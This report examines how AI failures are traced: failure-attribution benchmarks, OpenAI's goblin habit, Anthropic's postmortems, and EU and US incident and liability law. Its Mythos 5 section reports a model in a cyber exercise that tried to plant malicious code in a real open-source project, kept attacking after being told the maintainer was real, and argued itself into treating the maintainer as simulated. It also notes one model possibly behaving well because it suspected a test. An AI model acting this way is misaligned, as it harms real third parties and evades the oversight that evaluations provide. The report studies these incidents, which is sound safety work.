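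The same check is more encouraging for recent work on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time for the algorithm-built teams, and always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time for Magentic-One. Liao and colleagues scored 50.0% and 32.8%, far above these rates, so their method must use more than the position of the step.

### Planted errors that give themselves away

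Like planted training examples, planted errors in agent runs can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not compare one step with another. It found the planted error in all 311 *Who&When Pro* runs of an agent that plays text games, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. On a second agent system, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors.

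In the game runs, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, because of how the researchers had restarted the agent. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the correct answers, and both reached almost 100% accuracy by learning to find where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

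Training on planted errors can still help a model find natural ones. *AgenTracer* used replay and planted errors to train an eight-billion-parameter model, which then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When, where the failures are natural.

A model's internal activity may also contain information about the faulty step that is missing from its answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a small Qwen model given the best prompts identified the right step 14.3% of the time on the algorithm-built teams. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 47.6% of the time. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from patterns in the labels.

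The mix of planted and natural failures can decide which method looks best. On another benchmark, with 108 planted and 55 natural failures, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time were each right on 50.3% of the failures. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the planted failures but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. GPT-4.1 would be a much better choice for a developer whose agents fail without planted errors.

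## How AI companies and testers traced actual incidents

Nobody plants the cause of a real incident, so investigators have no known answer to check their findings against. But company engineers have records that outside researchers rarely see, including training rewards, user traffic and the date of every software change.

### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

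A few months later, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere in ChatGPT. An internet fashion for goblins would probably have spread more evenly across personalities.

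The Nerdy personality worked through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness could produce some mentions of goblins without any fault in training. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Neither this comparison nor BehaviorTrace requires gradients.

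Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but it does not show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. A stronger test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the response again.

#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without that prompt. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 300 to 900 per 100,000 responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 4 to 12 without it. One would expect this if the reward had strengthened a general tendency in the weights, which are the same whatever the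 prompt. But anything else in training that encouraged goblins under every prompt would have produced the same pattern.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the habit further. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its responses as fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on those examples mentions goblins even more often, whether or not the reward is still in place.

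This helps explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. When it searched the model's fine-tuning examples, it found many that contained goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5's habit therefore probably began with the reward and spread through the fine-tuning data, so removing only the reward might not have stopped it.

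#### What OpenAI did not test

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. Two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, so retiring it would probably have reduced them whatever the cause. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Both changes are sensible, but a later model that didn't mention goblins would not show which change had worked. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses the mentions without removing their cause.

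OpenAI's explanation lacks a leave-out retraining experiment, which would mean training the same model again without the Nerdy reward. It is still convincing, mainly because the comparison of personalities, the audit of rewards and the search of the fine-tuning data agree. The evidence is weakest on when the habit began. OpenAI does not specify which model's training it audited, and it concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 is best thought of as the index case. About five months passed between the first count of goblins and the published explanation on 29 April, though OpenAI was not searching for the cause for most of that time.

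### Three bugs at once

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report that the answers had got worse, a much vaguer symptom than the goblins, which engineers could search for by name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that these reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, as the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate faults in the systems that deliver the models to users.

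| Fault | Active | Models | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September, longer on some partners' platforms | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable next token was sometimes unavailable |

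The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model that accepted much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later requests tended to go there too, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

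The output corruption came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context.

The compiler bug existed before the complaints began. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the more probable ones. Finding the more probable tokens takes time when a model runs on many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests.

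In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently. They corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary, but it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

Removing the workaround caused the August failures by the but-for test, but they originated in an underlying fault. An engineer who looked for the last change before the failures began would have found the removal and could have reversed it. Doing so would have improved the answers without fixing the fault.

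#### Finding the bugs

The compiler bug was hard to trace because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. Engineers eventually isolated the faulty step in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The evidence that the bug affected these models is therefore strongest for Haiku 3.5 and weakest for Sonnet 4.

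The company's own tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rare fault is also hard to detect from an average success rate. Suppose a model normally succeeds on half of its tasks, and sending a request to the wrong server lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points. Reliably detecting such a small drop would take about 1.6 million tests before the change and as many after it. Privacy rules slowed the search too, by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults.

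### Three product changes

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its coding agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company immediately confirmed that the service it sells to other software developers was unaffected. That service uses the same models, so the cause was probably in the software around them. Even so, the investigation lasted from early March until 20 April, when Anthropic reversed the last of three changes.

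Anthropic made the earliest change deliberately on 4 March, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which Anthropic judged an acceptable trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

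On 26 March, engineers changed how Claude Code resumed a session after more than an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to restart. Because of a bug, it also deleted all but the latest reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

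Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, which was hard to reproduce inside the company. An unrelated experiment on the servers interfered, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising, but Anthropic already knew which changes to give the models. A model that had to search every recent change might also raise many false alarms.

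The last change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change four days after release.

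This step is the closest to a controlled removal in the two Anthropic investigations, because the model stayed the same while a line of the prompt changed. Anthropic adds that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the line might have had a different effect in another prompt.

Anthropic does not estimate how many of the complaints each change explains. One way to check the list for missing causes is to look at complaints made between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three faults was active except for users who had not yet installed the corrected version. If complaints stayed high then, something else was probably wrong too.

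### One cause or several?

Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when an outbreak has more than one source. Suppose eleven people stand in a row, and the third and ninth start the same rumour at the same moment. Everyone who hears it tells their neighbours one minute later. The sixth person, in the middle, is the last to hear. Once all eleven know, rumour centrality and the Jordan centre both pick the sixth person as the source, because both methods assume there is only one.

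A minute earlier, the snapshot would have shown two separate groups, with the sixth person still uninformed between them. A single source could not have produced both groups, so the investigator would have known to look for two sources.

When Anthropic's faults overlapped, the pooled complaints were like the later snapshot. They involved different models, weeks and problems. A single explanation, such as a deliberate cut in quality at busy times, which Anthropic firmly denied, would have had to cover them all. But the details that made the complaints confusing could also help separate the causes. For example, output corruption never affected customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, where a fault in the model itself should also have appeared.

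Overlapping faults can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Anthropic ended the output corruption on 2 September 2025, but the routing error continued to affect Sonnet 4 for two more days. An engineer who judged the repair by whether Sonnet 4 users stopped complaining might have decided that the corruption was not the problem.

Testing combinations of changes avoids this mistake, but the combinations soon become too numerous to test, as with groups of training examples. Engineers have some advantages over epidemiologists, since they usually have a dated list of changes and can reverse any of them. The comparison with an outbreak is also loose, because one software fault does not spread to another. The routing error and the output corruption would each have happened without the other.

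An investigator also has to decide when to stop looking. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of OpenAI's Codex team, reported that a search for the cause of similar complaints had found no single large fault. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. That may well be right, but an investigator who had missed a large fault would reach the same conclusion.

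The Codex team seems to have missed a fault in a security feature that first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes the fault, which the developer reported in January 2026 with a demonstration and measurements. This doesn't establish how many of the complaints the fault explained, but it means the team's list was incomplete.

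### Replaying an incident with different facts

In the summer of 2026, researchers investigated an incident by rerunning it with one part changed. On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents in a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

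During that run, Mythos 5 called the project's maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were a character in the exercise. The attack might therefore have been an honest mistake by a model that lacked the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by giving the model the facts.

They could do so because a model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They changed misleading words such as "persona" to neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access generated the result of every action, so the model could not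 harm anyone. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

The attack did not become rarer as the clarifications accumulated, as it should have if missing facts had caused it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

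These samples are small, so 3 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. But the difference between 25 and 3 is far too large to be chance, so the explicit prohibition had an effect that the facts alone did not have.

The replay therefore shows that better information about the maintainer would not have been enough to prevent the attack. A mistaken belief may still have played a role. The model gave its correct answers to direct questions, and it may have reasoned differently while working on the task. In many of the runs, it still described the maintainer as simulated.

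#### Other explanations

As an attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether new evidence explained this, the researchers had another AI model read the results of Mythos 5's actions without its reasoning. In 18 of 25 runs, the results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. They made no difference in six runs and supported a link in only one.

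Limited ability is not a good explanation either. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It made more invalid arguments like this than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues also put other models in the same situation. Six of the seven models in their main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

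The cause of this behaviour is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion allows them to finish the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about the training. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a different hypothesis from Anthropic, a kind of "momentum" in which the model takes its notes and earlier actions as signs that someone has already approved what it is doing.

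Both ideas could be true, since training could have made the model prone to momentum. The replays with clarifications were not a clean test of momentum, because the summary still recorded the steps the model had already taken against the maintainer. Researchers could test for momentum by removing those steps from the summary and leaving everything else the same. Testing the training hypothesis would require training a model differently, which only a developer could do with a model of this size. The study appeared on 23 October, almost three months after the security team noticed the transfers.

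### What outsiders could check

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own products, and AISI investigated an incident in its own testing, with close cooperation from Anthropic. All three had good access to records, but also some stake in the findings. A company may prefer to blame a bug it has already fixed rather than a deliberate decision to save money. Anthropic's April report is more credible because it admits that lowering the default amount of reasoning was the wrong decision.

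Claude Code users could check part of the report against their own session records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These changes fit a lower reasoning setting and the loss of earlier reasoning. The audit is good evidence that the decline was real, but weaker evidence about the cause, since other faults could have had the same effects.

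Users also disputed parts of Anthropic's account. One reported that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. This user wrote a program to counter five bad habits and found that results improved. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this seems too generous because the program changed several things at once and only one person judged the results. Other users complained that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which the report does not address.

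The 2025 report gave outside engineers less to work with. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. A proper automated test would check those results and warn engineers if the bug came back. Nobody outside OpenAI could have audited the goblin reward, because that required the training records.

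Companies also choose which investigations to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports covering the previous six months. Most outsiders can now see more than before, but they still can't tell how many investigations ended without an answer. Published cases probably make tracing look easier than it is, as solved food outbreaks do. For some incidents, legal reporting deadlines, which the next section covers, leave companies less choice about what to disclose.

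Independent investigators are beginning to get more access. AISI is sharing its transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks to investigate some other incidents in cybersecurity tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This should let METR check whether Anthropic's explanations also fit cases that Anthropic did not select.

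## What incident and liability law asks about causes

Companies could mostly choose whether to publish the investigations in the last section. Laws in the EU, California and New York now require some incident reports, and a new EU directive helps injured people get evidence from manufacturers. These laws mostly concern how an AI system's behaviour led to harm, whereas tracing concerns how training data or a software change led to the behaviour. A company can therefore often meet its legal duties, and an injured person can win a claim, without anyone finding out what caused the behaviour.

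### Who must report, and how soon

There are four main sets of reporting rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The other two are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*.

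| Rules | Who reports | Latest deadline | When the duty arises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A causal link to the system is established or reasonably likely |
| EU code | Developer that has signed the code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The developer establishes or reasonably suspects its model's involvement |
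| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |

These deadlines are much shorter than the months some investigations in the last section took, but a first report does not have to explain the cause. Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later.

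### What the EU wants to know about the cause

A serious incident under the AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. After reporting such an incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

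The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The words "in its concrete form" make the test easier to meet when there is a backup cause. In the earlier example of two infected employees, an outbreak that began on Wednesday would arguably not be the same harm as one that began on Monday, so the first employee would count as a cause. The draft also covers indirect causes, such as when an AI system analyses a scan wrongly and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result.

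This test compares the harm with what would have happened without the malfunction. It does not require the provider to determine whether the malfunction would have happened without certain training data. The European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025), which accompanies the guidance, does include a space in the final report for the provider's evaluation of "possible root causes". The word "possible" suggests that a plausible explanation would be enough.

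Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for permission. The draft guidance lists overwriting training datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files as examples. The rule matters because engineers often reverse a suspicious change as soon as they find it, as Anthropic did for a model on which it could not reproduce the compiler bug. A quick repair protects users but can make the fault impossible to study unless someone saves a copy of the system first. Retraining a separate copy without the suspected data would presumably not require notice, since the system in use stays the same.

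The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after release, and helping the organisations that use a system to monitor its operation. Logs kept for these purposes would show what a system did, but not the data it had learned from.

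In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including these logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear when incident reporting becomes mandatory. Artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the later dates for logging on its *Article 12* page but the original date of 2 August 2026 for reporting on its *Article 73* page. If both pages are right, providers will have to investigate incidents well before they have to keep the logs that would help them do so.

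#### Root causes in the code of practice

The code for general-purpose models covers causes in more detail. Following it is optional, because developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Those who sign it must update their first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, which it may do before it knows the cause.

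The final report must contain a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Training data also contributes to a model's outputs, but the text does not mention it, and developers need only report to the best of their knowledge. A developer could therefore describe the user's prompt and the filter that missed it, and state that it does not know why the model responded as it did.

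### Narrower duties in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier models, which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws cover only "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the incidents in the previous section seems to meet this definition.

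Both laws list the same four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The cause is not on the list. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Deciding whether an incident qualifies can still require a judgement about causes. For the largest harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the definition depends on whether the developer's activities "materially contribute" to them. This may be easier to show than but-for causation, because a model could contribute materially to a harm that would have happened anyway.

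The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*. It lets the state office in charge consider requiring more information after an incident, so the office could ask for a root cause analysis without a new law. But the act gives injured people no right to sue over violations, and a large developer can still argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm.

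### A claim over a dangerous dose

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation and treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

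Suppose that in 2027 a woman asks a new health app how much of a painkiller she can take. The app recommends four times the maximum safe dose. She takes that dose and spends a week in hospital with liver damage. The company that sells the app made it by fine-tuning another company's model. She has a screenshot of the answer, but nobody knows which training data caused it.

Her hospital records should prove the damage. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. If the app had given her bad investment advice instead, she would need to rely on a different law.

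A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must presume a defect if the injured user shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury while she was using the app in a reasonably foreseeable way. Recommending four times the safe dose looks like an obvious malfunction. The company might reply that the app warned users not to rely on it for doses, and the court would have to consider how the app was labelled and presented.

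**Evidence.** Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the app was defective. Her request must be necessary and proportionate. She would probably get the log of her conversation, the app's test results on questions about doses, and earlier complaints, but a request for the entire pretraining dataset would be much harder to justify.

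**Causal link.** If she establishes the defect and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. Liver damage after dangerous advice about a painkiller seems to fit. The company can rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that she asked the question after taking the tablets.

A user who claims that an app injured her by giving the wrong dose must be ready to say what the app told her, whether she was using it in a foreseeable way, whether she followed its advice, and whether something else could have caused the injury. She does not have to say which training documents led the model to give the wrong dose.

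#### When the malfunction is less obvious

Her claim would be harder to prove if the app had made no obvious mistake. Suppose a flattering chatbot spends weeks agreeing with a man who doubts that he needs his heart medicine. He stops taking it and has a heart attack. Even with the full conversation, he may be unable to prove that the chatbot was defective or that it changed his decision.

The directive has another presumption for such cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely but, despite the disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.

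The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely", and this could decide the case. Suppose 3 in 1,000 similar patients stop taking their medicine without using such a chatbot, and 5 in 1,000 stop when they use one. If the chatbot never persuades anyone to continue, two of those five stopped because of it, so the probability that it changed this man's decision is 40%. Without other evidence, a court that required more than 50% would reject the presumption. Details of his conversations could change the estimate, but finding the training data that made the chatbot flattering would hardly affect it.

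#### When the source does matter

The source of the wrong dose matters more to the two companies than to the woman who took it. The app company is liable for a defective component it built into its product, and so is the component's maker. If a court finds both liable, it can hold them jointly and severally liable, which means she can recover the full amount from either. Their liability is not reduced if a stranger also contributed, for instance by planting false doses on a website the model learned from. Even if the error began with that stranger, the woman would not have to find them to be paid.

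The company that pays her can seek money from the other under national law. The developer of the original model can avoid liability by proving that its model was probably not defective when released, or that the defect came from the app's design. The developer could try the test suggested earlier, fine-tuning a different model on the app company's data. But even if that model also recommended the wrong dose, the original model might still have contributed, so the result might not settle how much each company should pay.

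### The records that tracing needs

Such a test is possible only if the app company has kept its fine-tuning data. The table compares the records that were useful in earlier sections with those named in the reporting and record-keeping rules.

| Record | AI Act, Articles 12 and 73 | EU code, incident and documentation rules | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of the training data | Draft guidance requires notice before overwriting them in an investigation | Not named | Not named |
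| Checkpoints, reward logs and model descent | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Agent traces | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Inputs and outputs that led to a serious incident | Not named |
| Deployment changes | Events that may lead to a substantial modification | Events that led to an incident, and how software components fit together | Release dates of new and substantially modified models |

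Reward logs and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, are among the most useful records for tracing a behaviour that arose in training. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward by comparing scored responses, and TracIn needs checkpoints to estimate which training examples had the most effect. The AI Act's separate rules on technical documentation cover training data, but a description of a dataset is not enough to retrain a model with part of the data removed.

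The product liability directive does not require manufacturers to keep records. A court can order disclosure only of evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never saved its reward logs cannot hand them over, and it is unclear whether their absence would count against it. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to keep fewer records, though good records could help it rebut a presumption or recover money from a supplier.

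The time limits for suing and for keeping records also don't match. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The code requires developers to keep records for at least five years, but only of serious incidents they have identified, so records of ordinary conversations may be deleted long before a claimant sues.

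#### Public summaries of training data

SB 53's preamble mentions an older California law that requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems. The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. These documents can help a claimant decide what to ask for. If a summary lists a collection of medical forums, for example, the claimant could ask how the company checked it for false doses.

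Summaries are unlikely to identify a source, because the evidence in earlier sections depends on finer details. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour, but a summary of billions of documents would not list them. In the sycophancy experiment, the important fact was which models had written the chosen and rejected responses. A summary that named the models behind each synthetic dataset would be much more useful than one that gave only the dataset's size and subject.

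### Should developers keep more, and who should see it?

The main argument for wider record-keeping is that nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that the European Commission wants providers to track relevant information before an incident, because this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice a problem. Fairness is another argument, since manufacturers usually know far more about how a product works than the people it injures, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out in its discussion of the new directive.

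Keeping more of the same records may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are inadequate when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log may record that a doctor approved an AI system's diagnosis, but not whether the doctor had time to check it.

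Cost is a weaker objection to keeping training records than it first appears. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Five hundred checkpoints would take up a thousand terabytes and cost $20,000 a month to store, at $20 per terabyte. Saving the extra information needed to restart training exactly would multiply this several times, but the total would still be a small part of the cost of developing such a model. Using the records to retrain a model would cost more than storing them.

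Privacy is a more serious objection, because conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details, confessions and business secrets. Keeping all of them for ten years in case of a lawsuit would put many people at risk of a leak to help a few. Storing only digital fingerprints of the text would avoid this, but Nautiyal found that a fingerprint cannot replace the original. A better compromise may be to delete ordinary conversations quickly but preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone reports harm, although this would miss harms that people notice late. The case for keeping lists of datasets, parent models, reward rules and software changes for years is stronger, because they contain much less personal information.

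Companies also have good reasons to protect trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot from a developer's choice of data and rewards. This is a better argument against publishing the records than against showing them to an investigator in confidence. The directive lets courts order disclosure and take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

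Officials' access to information about AI models varies by jurisdiction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information about general-purpose models and access to them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect training records. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must anonymise and aggregate the annual summaries it will publish from 2027. Outside researchers will be able to use these summaries to count incidents, but not to check a company's explanation of any particular incident.

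Even full access to the documents would not let an investigator test a suspected cause in the training data, because the test may require retraining the model. Few regulators or courts have the computers or staff to do that. The investigator could instead choose the experiment and have the developer run it under supervision, which would also keep the data and weights inside the company.
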